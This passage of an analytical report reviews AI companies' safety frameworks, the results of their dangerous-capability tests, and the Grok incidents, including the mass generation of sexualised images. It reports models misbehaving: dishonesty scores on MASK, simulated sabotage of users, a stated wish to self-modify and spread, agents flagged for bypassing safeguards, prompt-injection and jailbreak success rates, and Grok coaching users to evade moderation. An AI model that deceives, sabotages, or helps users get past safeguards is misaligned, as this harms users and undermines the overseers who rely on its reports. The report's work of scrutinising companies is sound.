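| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for such stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to use in a crime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere argues that research on catastrophic risks is immature. It says that studies of biological risk look at access to information but neglect the later steps towards a weapon, and that they do not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet.

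This second argument was somewhat persuasive in early 2025, and Anthropic's later difficulty interpreting its own biology tests supports it. But weak evidence is a reason to run better tests. Cohere agrees that the field needs more work on methods, yet its framework does not commit it to testing its own models for these dangers in the meantime.

The argument about context was stronger, but it has since weakened. Cohere offers Command A+ as open source, and its website calls the model its "most powerful language model yet". Openflows' *Cohere Releases Powerful Open-Source Model as Secure Alternative*, a brief summary of press coverage, dates the release of the company's most capable model to May 2026. People who download such a model do not have an employer checking how they use it. Cohere wrote that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot, so by its own reasoning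 the "low" likelihoods for malware and abuse material no longer hold for a downloadable model.

Cohere also has customers beyond ordinary offices. In June 2025, it cited the framework while promoting a partnership to supply AI to allied governments, and described defence and intelligence services as early adopters of AI (Cohere, 2025). Cohere cannot monitor a fully private deployment, and the framework leaves monitoring to the customer.

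#### Cohere's framework and the Seoul text

The Seoul commitments let each company decide which risks are severe, so leaving out CBRN weapons is not automatically a breach. But Cohere argues that AI's contribution to a biological attack is speculative, not that such an attack would be mild, so it does not address severity as the commitments required. Of the dangers that most frameworks cover, Cohere's framework addresses only cybercrime in any detail.

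Cohere's release rule, which it calls its "bright line", is that a new model is acceptable if tests show no significant regression from the previous version. Cohere promises to investigate and fix any regression before launch. It also publishes results on some benchmarks, such as BOLD, which measures bias in generated text.

But comparing a model with its predecessor is a poor way to detect new dangers. If both models answer 10% of requests for help with a weapon, but only the new model's answers work, the new model is far more dangerous even though the refusal rate hasn't regressed. The word "significant" also allows gradual decline. If a drop of one percentage point doesn't count as significant, the refusal rate could fall from 95% to 85% over ten releases without any of them failing the test.

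Cohere is clearer than xAI or Amazon about who decides whether to release a model. Its chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. Before major releases, an outside firm tries to break into the model and the software package that contains it. These tests can reveal whether an attacker could steal data or weights, but not whether the model could teach someone to make a pathogen. Outside groups may also take part in Cohere's wider attempts to make its models misbehave, though Cohere does not promise this for every model.

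Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave Cohere 8%, the lowest score of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere rejects planning for catastrophes, so it was bound to do badly on them. The score is therefore stronger evidence of what Cohere left out than against its reasons for leaving it out.

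Cohere promised to update the framework as best practices developed, but no later version seems to exist.

### Magic's coding trigger

Magic, also a small company behind the frontier, instead postponed most of the work until one of its models passes a chosen test score. The main rule of its *AGI Readiness Policy*, quoted by METR, applies if a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, at the end of a training run. Magic must then add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before developing models much further or releasing that one publicly. If the tests are not ready when a model passes 50%, Magic will halt development until they are.

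A score of 50% on programming problems is an easily checked warning sign, though it does not mean that a model is dangerous. The reasonable assumption is that a model too weak to code well is unlikely to be much use for a sophisticated cyberattack. In its sample policy for developers behind the frontier, METR similarly recommends starting with simple tests and running more thorough ones once a model passes a threshold for general capability.

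Magic's policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and pay for their own computers through cybercrime, and potentially biological weapons. It describes a worrying level of ability for each. For cyberattacks, one sign is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. This threshold is more precise than Microsoft's "meaningful uplift", although Magic calls its levels illustrative and left the detailed tests for later.

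Magic's trigger is also fixed, so it does not rise as rivals improve. On a later version of LiveCodeBench, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 89.0%, and the six models on its model card all scored above 77%. The questions change between versions, so these scores are not directly comparable with Magic's 50% threshold. Even so, any competitive coding model that Magic trained now would almost certainly reach that threshold.

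The main weakness is that Magic could respond too late. It measures the score after a training run, when a dangerous model could already exist, and promises stronger protection against theft only once it sees evidence that its models are proficient at one of the listed threats. Someone might steal a model before that protection is in place. Outsiders also cannot see the score unless Magic publishes it.

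There is little reliable information about Magic since then. Superfresh AI (2026), a weak source that reviews AI products, puts Magic's team at 23 people. In June 2026 it found no price list or sign-up page on Magic's website, which still linked to the policy. METR's index showed no update to the policy in late 2025, although Magic had promised to publish its full set of safeguards once it finished implementing the policy. The simplest explanation is that Magic had not trained a model above the 50% threshold. It could also have passed the threshold and broken its promise, but no public evidence suggests this.

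The postponement seems proportionate for a company of Magic's size, which could not easily run Microsoft's review process. A model that is never released to the public also poses little risk of misuse by customers.

### What Mistral, IBM and Inflection offer

IBM's only known substitute for a framework is the summary of its existing governance practices that METR noted. Mistral and Inflection have no known substitute. None of the three companies seems to have explained publicly why it has no framework.

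The EU Code of Practice requires its signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework, so Mistral may have a confidential one. A confidential framework could help regulators, but it would not fulfil the Seoul promise to publish one.

### Four points of comparison

| Company | Risks covered | A threshold a model could fail | Named consequence | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | None; MR scores only determine the level of scrutiny | Committee approval at MR5; a pause "when necessary" | None required |
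| Cohere | Discrimination, insecure code, abuse material, malware | Significant regression from the previous model | Fix before launch | Penetration tests before major releases |
| Magic | Cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication, potentially biological weapons | 50% on LiveCodeBench | Full tests and planned safeguards; a halt if the tests are not ready | Expert input on test design |
| IBM | No framework for severe risks | None known | None known | None known |
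| Mistral AI | Nothing published | None known | None known | None known |
| Inflection AI | Nothing published | None known | None known | None known |

Nvidia covers more of the usual severe risks than Cohere, but Cohere has a clearer rule for when a model fails. Of the three, only Magic covers severe risks and sets both a numerical threshold and a consequence for reaching it. Its framework is also among the least detailed, so length and coverage are poor guides to how much a framework would constrain a company.

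Checklists can hide this difference. METR credits both Nvidia and Magic with conditions for halting development, although Nvidia only mentions pausing when necessary, while Magic specifies a benchmark and a score. METR does not credit Magic with conditions for halting deployment, even though the same condition would also delay a public release.

None of the three companies promises to let an outside organisation check whether it follows its framework. Checking Magic's compliance would require little more than confirming a benchmark score. Checking Nvidia's would be much harder, because an auditor could confirm that a committee had approved a model but would have no threshold for judging that decision.

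## What the companies' own safety tests found

Amazon and xAI seem to have published more test results than the other signatories covered here. In Amazon's tests, one model answered most of the dangerous biology questions it should have refused, and another improved people's plans for radiological attacks. Amazon judged both models below its thresholds and released them. xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, and it rarely published the figure showing whether a model met its limit on weapons questions. There is no public evidence that any of these companies held back a model because of a test result.

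### Nova Premier's answers about biology

In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon (2025) describe the company's first published evaluation under its framework. Nova Premier was then Amazon's most capable model. For biological weapons, Amazon brought in an outside assessor, Nemesys Insights, which selected 120 prompts, half about synthetic biology and half about microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each response.

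Of the 120 prompts, Nova Premier refused 17%, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts the model should definitely not answer. Amazon reports a failure rate of 61%, which implies that the experts had marked about 72 of the 120 prompts this way. If so, the model directly answered the marked prompts almost as often (61%) as the rest (71%, or 34 of 48).

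The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for risk, where lower is safer. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. Amazon concluded that the model was safe for public release.

Both conclusions can be true because a model has to meet several conditions to cross the threshold, and Nemesys mainly tested the first.

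| Condition | Evidence on Nova Premier |
|---|---|
| The model gives expert-level instruction | Accurate but incomplete answers to most prompts |
| Its help goes materially beyond public research and tools | None; the study had no comparison group |
| A non-expert can use the help | None; no non-experts took part |
| That person can reliably produce a weapon | Only indirect, from tests on laboratory protocols |
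| That person can also deploy it | Only indirect, from prompts about delivery systems |

The weak refusals did not block the release either, because Amazon had concluded that the model was below the threshold. A model that answered 61% of restricted questions would have far exceeded xAI's 2025 limit.

However, Nemesys did not show that Nova Premier failed any of the other conditions, and Amazon's conclusion requires that it failed at least one. The best evidence that it did comes from two tests on finding and fixing mistakes in laboratory protocols. Nova Premier scored 48% on ProtocolQA, where experts average 79%, and 23% on BioLP-bench, where they average 38%. A novice would probably need more reliable help than that. But Amazon later reported that the model scored 30% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where expert virologists average 22%.

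Amazon was probably right that Nova Premier was below the threshold, but it was more confident than its evidence justified. Krishna and colleagues themselves describe Nemesys's work as a limited exploratory analysis and promise more rigorous studies of later models. The 120 prompts covered only biology, and for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Amazon reported little beyond multiple-choice questions.

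### Filters in Amazon's cyber and research tests

Nova Premier solved one of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench (2.5%) without guidance, the same number as its predecessor, Nova Pro. Each challenge requires a model to recover a hidden piece of text from a vulnerable program.

This low score is weaker evidence of limited ability because Amazon's content filters were on for at least part of the test. In one challenge, the model planned a correct attack, but a filter stopped it before it finished. In several others, it outlined the right approach but did not carry it out. Krishna and colleagues attribute this mostly to safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. If they are right, the score understates what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Amazon's two-stage testing is supposed to prevent this.

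Amazon's own security staff ran the other cyber tests. They tried to get the model to write malware that security software would not detect, and to find flaws in older versions of open-source programs that had been fixed in later versions. Amazon reports that the model's guardrails worked well, but gives no success rate. This is useful evidence about the safeguards but shows little about the model's underlying ability.

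The evidence on automated AI research is much stronger, and it shows that Nova Premier was far below the threshold. Amazon gave the model tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, and METR rescored its work on six of them by hand. Every solution either did not work or was materially worse than the reference solution. METR thought better prompts or modest fine-tuning were unlikely to change the result.

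Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked on a research project under adversarial conditions. Automated judges flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents for possible unsafe behaviour, such as bypassing safeguards, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. Amazon attributed the increase to more complex behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold. This is unsurprising because an agent could behave very badly in a simulation without being able to automate AI research.

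METR examined logs from these simulations and saw no signs of sabotage or strategic deception. But filters had been active, so METR recommended repeating some of the tests without them in case the filters had hidden something. Amazon's next evaluation report mentions such simulations in its introduction but gives no results from them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate continued to rise.

### Nova 2.0 Lite and radiological attacks

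Amazon's second evaluation used a much larger uplift study, which Nemesys ran with nearly 800 participants (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*). Nemesys judged the model to be below the CBRN threshold overall, but found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological attacks. Participants who had the model's help wrote plans with better scientific and technical parts. Amazon responded by extending its filters and monitoring the relevant topics more closely.

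This is the best example of useful testing by any of the wider signatories. The study found a specific danger, and Amazon acted on it even though the model was below the threshold at which the framework requires additional safeguards.

The result also casts doubt on xAI's decision not to test Grok 4 for radiological or nuclear capabilities. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company again relied on government controls over information and materials. That argument is stronger for nuclear weapons, where Nemesys found no comparable problem. For radiological attacks, a model that scored much lower than Grok 4 on most science tests still gave meaningful help with planning.

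Amazon describes the study in a single paragraph that does not give the size of the uplift, the participants' backgrounds or the tools available to the comparison group. If plans made without the model averaged 4 out of 10, an average of 5 with the model would be a modest concern and an average of 8 would be alarming, but Amazon could have called either "meaningful". The company had a good reason to withhold the plans, but the average scores would have been much less sensitive. Outsiders learned more from the 120 prompts for Nova Premier than from this study, which had hundreds of participants.

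Amazon also does not say whether it added the filters before or after the launch, or whether Nemesys repeated the study with them in place.

#### Cyber scores and METR's review

Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 Cybench challenges (10%) without guidance and 15% with it, up from 2.5% and 7.5% for Nova Premier. Most of the improvement was on the easiest challenges. Amazon also tested the model on Hack The Box, a service with realistic practice networks. The model worked alone at first, then with extra information where it had failed, and finally as an assistant to a person. Amazon saw only a marginal improvement, in cloud security, and concluded that the model was below the cyber threshold. No outside organisation seems to have reviewed that conclusion.

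METR reviewed only the threshold for automated AI research and agreed that the model was below it, based mainly on RE-Bench transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also told METR how it had tested the model and how long it might have used the model internally before release, which helped METR rule out a severe underestimate of the risk. METR does not describe any tests of its own.

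Krishna and colleagues write in their introduction that external reviewers agree the model "is safe for public release". This overstates the reviews. Nemesys assessed CBRN weapons and METR assessed automated research. METR did not say in its published statement whether the model was safe to release.

#### Eight weeks between launch and report

Nova 2.0 Lite launched on 2 December 2025, and the evaluation report is dated 27 January 2026, 56 days later. Amazon had promised to publish test information at launch. It may have kept to the wording of that promise, because its 2025 technical report on the Nova 2 models could have included a short account of the tests.

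Unless that earlier report mentioned the radiological finding, customers used the model for eight weeks before the public could learn of it, even though the tests may well have been finished before the launch. A half-page summary on launch day would have been enough to disclose the finding.

### Grok's scores against xAI's limits

xAI's two release limits, 50% for dishonesty on MASK and 5% for restricted questions, applied from 20 August 2025 until 30 June 2026. The table compares the published results with them.

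| Model | Release | Model card | MASK dishonesty rate | Restricted or dangerous questions that got through | Limits at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | By 17 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | No figure | Draft framework only |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Late August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No figure | 50% and 5% |
| Grok 4.1 | By 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Biology 3%, chemistry 0% | 50% and 5% |
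| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | No figure | 50% and 5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67% (new grading) | Biology 2.1%, chemistry 3.3% | None published |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | 1.90% (new grading) | Biology 0%, chemistry 0% | None published |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | None known | None known | None known | None published |

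At least two other models, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.3, came out during this period. Grok 4 Fast had its own model card.

xAI became much more punctual. Its card for Grok 4 came out at least 34 days after the release, which Nolan had reported by 17 July. Grok 4.5 had to wait six days for its card, going by the launch date in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Grok 4.6 had one on the day it came out.

Outsiders had almost no way to check whether xAI met its weapons limit. xAI released three of the models in the table while the limit was in force, but published a figure for restricted questions only for Grok 4.1. For Grok 4.20, it wrote only that its filter refused "almost all" direct requests, which could mean 96% or 99.9%.

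#### The breach by Grok Code Fast 1

Six days after adopting the 50% limit, xAI published a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for Grok Code Fast 1. *The MASK Benchmark*, the paper that introduced the test, reports lower rates, with models lying in 20% to 60% of cases.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) does not mention the limit. xAI wrote that the result did not raise serious concerns because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. It added that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in the dangerous areas it had tested. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called these explanations excuses and questioned why coding agents should matter less for loss of control.

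The objection is good because a coding agent can edit files and run commands, and users often rely on its account of what it did. xAI also acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general conversation. But MASK does not test whether a model lies about its coding work, so a poor score is weak evidence that this model was dangerous. The breach is better evidence about the limit, which apparently did not bind xAI even in the first week after the limit was set.

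#### Grok 4.1's near miss

Grok 4.1 scored 49% on MASK when it reasoned before answering. The test has 1,000 questions, so random variation alone gives a margin of about three percentage points either way, and the result doesn't show that the model's true rate was below the 50% limit. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that honesty training had reduced lying, but the rate was still higher than Grok 4's 43%. Grok 4.1 was also more likely than Grok 4 to abandon a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one, scoring 19% with reasoning and 23% without, compared with 7% for Grok 4.

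Grok 4.1 apparently met the limit on weapons questions. xAI's filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and no chemistry questions, so the model would have passed even if it had answered everything the filter missed. The filter did much worse against prompts designed to defeat it, missing 20% for biology and 12% for chemistry. The final share of questions answered could still have been below 5%. For example, if the model refused nine in ten of the biology questions that got past the filter, users would have received answers to only 2%. But xAI published no figure for the filter and model together, and did not say whether the limit applied to such attacks.

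xAI also disclosed in the same card that its earlier refusal results, which it had presented as covering six languages, came only from English prompts. In those tests, Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 each answered about 0% of the harmful requests. In the first properly multilingual test, Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without.

#### Grok 4.20's trade-offs

The improvement in honesty from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 is hard to interpret. xAI tested the new model on a modified version of MASK without describing the changes, but it reports the same 43% for Grok 4 as in the original card. If xAI did not rerun Grok 4 on the modified version, part of the drop to 27% could come from an easier test.

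xAI thought the drop might come from a better ability to follow instructions. That ability also had a cost. When the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32% of test scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

The model was also much less safe as an agent than in conversation. It answered almost no harmful chat requests but complied with 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a public test that includes fraud and harassment. Grok 4's rate was 14%. On AgentDojo, which measures whether hidden or hostile instructions can hijack an agent, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2% for Grok 4. xAI's limits covered neither result, so both could get much worse without affecting the release.

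Some other results were better. The model sabotaged its user in 14% of simulated situations designed to elicit sabotage, down from 23% for Grok 4. But when xAI asked the model what it would choose to do without duties or constraints, its answers included modifying itself and spreading. These answers may only echo fiction in the training data, but they concern the kind of preferences that xAI planned to measure in its draft framework, a plan it later dropped.

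#### What changed in the later cards

Grok 4.5 and 4.6 refused dangerous requests very reliably in SpaceXAI's tests. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology and chemistry question in two internal test sets. It complied with 0.04% of requests in a standard set of jailbreak attacks, but its compliance rate on another public jailbreak test rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. With these results, both models would have met xAI's two old limits, although the tests had changed.

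These cards no longer include AgentHarm or AgentDojo, the two tests on which Grok 4.20 did much worse than Grok 4. They also have no test for harmful manipulation, although xAI's June 2026 framework covers it. xAI had tested Grok 4.20 for manipulation with a word game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. For loss of control, the cards report little beyond the honesty test and a measure of how easily the model agrees with a user's mistaken claims.

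SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.6 card five days after publication and corrected four results, including the MASK score. It listed the corrections but not the original numbers, so readers of the new version cannot see how large the errors were.

There is no known card for Grok 4.7. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's "best-calibrated" so far. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company claimed record scores on two tests of whether models block malicious biology and hacking requests. These claims concern only the safeguards. The earlier cards are a poor guide to what the model could do without safeguards, because Grok 4.7 has a new and larger base model.

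### Stronger models with narrower tests

Both companies used several of the same public tests, which allows a rough comparison of their models.

| Test | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite | Grok 4 | Grok 4.6 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 84% | 82% | 87% | 90% | 61% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | 66% | 71% | 83% | 85% | 43% |
| Repairing protocols (ProtocolQA) | 48% | 49% | 76% | Different version | 79% |
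| Finding protocol mistakes (BioLP-bench) | 23% | 24% | 47% | Not reported | 38% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 30% | 29% | 60% | 67% | 22% |
| Hacking without guidance (Cybench) | 2.5% | 10% | 43% | Not reported | None |

The companies ran these tests differently. xAI tested Grok without its safeguards, while filters probably lowered some of Amazon's scores. xAI also reported two scores for Grok 4 on the virology test, 60% in 2025 and 55% in a later model card, perhaps because the first test used only questions without images. But the differences between the companies' scores are too large for these details to explain fully.

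By these measures, Grok 4 was considerably more dangerous than either Nova model, and xAI called the model's expert-level biology the "area of highest concern". The company responded by adding filters for biological and chemical weapons. None of the Grok model cards describes an uplift study, while Amazon ran one with nearly 800 people for a much weaker model, so the companies' testing was not proportionate to the risk.

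### MAI and Nemotron

Microsoft and Nvidia have published much less about severe risks. The main documents on MAI-Thinking-1 and Nemotron 3 Ultra contain no results from structured tests of dangerous capabilities.

Both models trailed the leading models, which is a fair argument for lighter testing. But Nova 2.0 Lite was also well behind, and it still helped with radiological planning in a way its benchmark scores would not have predicted. Microsoft and Nvidia may have models with similarly unexpected capabilities without knowing it.

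The lack of published results also protects these companies from criticism. Critics can cite the 44 biology prompts that Nova Premier should have refused because Amazon published the number. MAI-Thinking-1 and Nemotron 3 Ultra could have done better or worse, but readers can't tell without comparable figures.

### How much a good result proves

Developers are in some ways the best people to test their own models, because they can start before release, switch off the safeguards and fine-tune the model to bring out its full ability. Results that make a model look dangerous are fairly credible, since the developer has little reason to invent them. Results that make it look safe deserve more suspicion, because the developer chose the tests and decided how much effort to put into them.

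SpaceXAI's cards show how much a test's set-up can affect the score. On CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce and exploit known software flaws, SpaceXAI reported in July 2026 that Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored zero, because Opus refused to take part. A month later, SpaceXAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, which Anthropic had measured without safeguards. A reader of the first card could have concluded that Opus was harmless, when it was almost as capable as Grok on this test. Refusals could also be hiding some of Nova Premier's hacking ability, though probably much less of it.

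Even the basic conditions of a test can be unclear. In July, SpaceXAI wrote that it had measured Grok 4.5's hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge with safeguards on. In August, it reported identical scores for that model in a section on tests without production safeguards. Either the safeguards made no difference, or one of the descriptions is wrong.

A company can also design a test that suits its own model. HackerBench is SpaceXAI's private test of whether models refuse harmful hacking requests, and Grok 4.7 reportedly set a record on it. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7%. Grok may be safer here, but a result from someone else's test would be more convincing. SpaceXAI decided which requests count as harmful and may have trained its safeguards with similar ones in mind.

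Outside reviewers can correct for some of this, depending on what they get to see. Amazon names its reviewers and reports their conclusions, but one of them, METR, worked mainly from transcripts and scores Amazon had produced. Transcripts can show that a model failed a task, but they are less useful for judging whether it would have succeeded with better tools or without filters.

xAI gave outside evaluators more direct access. They tested an early version of Grok 4.20 for refusals and deceptive behaviour, and a version of Grok 4.6 without the usual restrictions for cyber capabilities. SpaceXAI writes that the second group confirmed its own findings. But it does not identify the evaluators or publish their reports, and the version of Grok 4.20 they tested was not the one that xAI finally released.

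## How Grok behaved after release

Grok has been involved in several public incidents since February 2025, but xAI's frameworks did not cover most of the harm. The most likely breach is Grok's production of sexualised images of children. xAI stated in the framework in force at the time that it trains its models to refuse clearly criminal requests that could severely harm others. The other incidents mainly show how xAI tests changes to a live product and how quickly it responds to problems.

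| Incident | Framework at the time | Closest clause | Breach of the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions and antisemitic posts, February to July 2025 | Draft | Covers only models not yet in development | No |
| Alleged dismissal of an engineer for raising safety concerns, September 2025 | August 2025 | Protection for staff who report non-compliance | Possibly, if the allegation is true |
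| Sexualised images of adults, from December 2025 | December 2025 | Rapid response to the risks the framework covers | Probably not, for most of them |
| Sexualised images of children, from December 2025 | December 2025 | Refusal of clearly criminal requests that risk severe harm | Possibly |
| AI training on third parties' data, November 2026 | June 2026 | None on privacy | No |

### Changed instructions and antisemitic posts in 2025

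An engineer can edit a model's system prompt in minutes, and the edit affects every user without new training. In February 2025, such an edit made Grok ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*), and the company reversed the change.

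In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed another unauthorised edit and promised to publish its system prompts, review changes before they took effect and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic abuse on X, the social network that xAI then owned. The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) linked the posts to new instructions. The law professor Nate Persily told the paper that the bigger question was whether users had provoked the posts or the instructions had been flawed all along. xAI apologised and gave an explanation that combined the two, saying that for 16 hours an update had left the bot prone to echoing users' extremist posts.

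xAI did not blame a rogue employee this time. Either nobody tested the update against hostile posts, or the tests missed an obvious problem. Members of Congress asked about this in a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025). They wanted to know what safety testing xAI completes before it deploys updates to Grok, and requested written answers by 11 August. xAI does not seem to have published a reply.

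None of this breached xAI's framework, because the only version at the time was the draft, which did not cover Grok 3 or Grok 4. In the draft, xAI also said only that it intended to appoint risk owners.

xAI published its August framework six weeks after the antisemitic posts. In it, the company wrote that it had assessed its models in real-world settings and that they "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities". It mainly meant deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users. A bot that echoes its users' extremism is at least close to sycophantic. xAI could reply that the fault lay in the instructions rather than the model, but the public used the two together.

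In the August text, xAI also promised to monitor Grok's public replies on X so that it could respond rapidly to untruthfulness or sycophancy. This clause would have fitted the July incident fairly well. By that standard, the 16-hour response in July was reasonable, though less impressive given that xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May.

### The sexualised images

In late December 2025, xAI began letting anyone with an X account have Grok edit a photograph and post the result publicly. Users asked it to undress real women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. The requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

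Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January. That was about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. There are two estimates of how many were sexual:

- The New York Times used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, and staff checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were probably sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in total.
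- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classified 12,995 as sexualised (65%), which scales up to about 3 million.

The estimates differ partly because the Center also included men and children. Its definition covered people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses. Neither figure separates images made without the subject's consent from the rest, so 3 million is not a count of victims.

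The Center found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, which gives an estimate of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, random variation alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Even the low end of that range would be a very serious failure. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the total as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is a central estimate and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

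#### How xAI responded

Ars Technica reported on 2 January, in *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), that it could find no official acknowledgement of the problem from xAI, X or Musk. An apology was circulating, but Grok had generated it at a user's request.

X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. The next day, 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample were still publicly accessible. The restrictions did not initially cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

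Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that the model refuses to produce anything illegal. He attributed any failures to "adversarial hacking" of prompts and said xAI would fix them immediately. His first statement could be true even if the Center's estimate is right, because the Center also counted images of children in underwear or swimwear.

#### What the framework required

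xAI dated its revised framework 30 December, so it was in force for nearly all of this period. It described Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage because the company could observe public interactions and respond rapidly. The promise applied to "risks such as the kind contemplated herein", which meant mainly mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control. xAI could therefore argue that it never promised a rapid response to sexual images.

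If the clause applied, xAI did not meet it. xAI took eight days from the start of the surge to restrict the feature, and two weeks to ban the edits that had caused most of the outcry. In the first nine days, Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, by the newspaper's cautious estimate. These posts were easy to monitor because they were public and xAI owned the platform.

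The clause on refusals is more of a problem for xAI. xAI says its "most basic safeguard" is to train and instruct its models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes with a risk of severe harm to others. The clause sets no minimum number of victims. A request to sexualise a photograph of a child would often fall within it, as would some requests involving adults. But xAI promised to train and instruct its models, not to stop every bad answer, so whether it breached the clause would depend on whether it made a serious effort.

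*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI relaxed its internal rules on sexual material during 2025. The investigation relies partly on anonymous former employees. One person who worked with the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. This figure is an impression, and it was not specifically about children. Neither Musk nor xAI responded to the Post's request for comment.

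The framework only says that xAI "may" review an incident afterwards, and xAI does not seem to have published a review of this one. xAI also wrote that it would update the framework in response to incidents, but the next version took six months and did not mention sexual images. It did add that xAI may re-evaluate a model when its use, or its integration into the company's systems, materially increases risk. Adding image editing to X would probably have qualified. However, xAI also removed the sentence about rapid response from the passage on loss of control, which weakened the promise that best fitted this incident.

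Safety frameworks often omit sexual images. Cohere's is the main exception among the wider signatories. It covers child sexual abuse material, a choice that looks better after Grok's behavior than it did in early 2025.

xAI also had plenty of warning. In August 2025, six days before xAI's framework came out, a group of non-profits asked US authorities to investigate the "Spicy" mode of its image generator (in the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025)). Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's own safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children.

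### Investigations and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and authorities in Britain, India, California, the EU and elsewhere opened investigations. In January, 35 US attorneys general wrote to xAI. They acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems but argued that Grok "merits special attention", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection law.

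On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. They accuse Musk's companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safety while promoting a mode designed to produce nudity. Virginia alleges in its complaint, quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The states want damages, penalties and court orders.

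Two of Virginia's allegations bear on xAI's defence that people misused the product. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026) reports the suit's allegation that investigators found that Grok told users which words to avoid to get past its moderation. Virginia also alleges that the paywall let the company profit from the images without stopping them. No court has ruled on these claims.

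The same day, X's safety team posted a statement that did not directly address the suits. The team said X had blocked prompts that could generate such images and had worked with law enforcement. It blamed users who broke the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". SpaceX, which now owns both xAI and X, is suing at least two people for allegedly using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. More than a dozen people have sued SpaceX over images of themselves.

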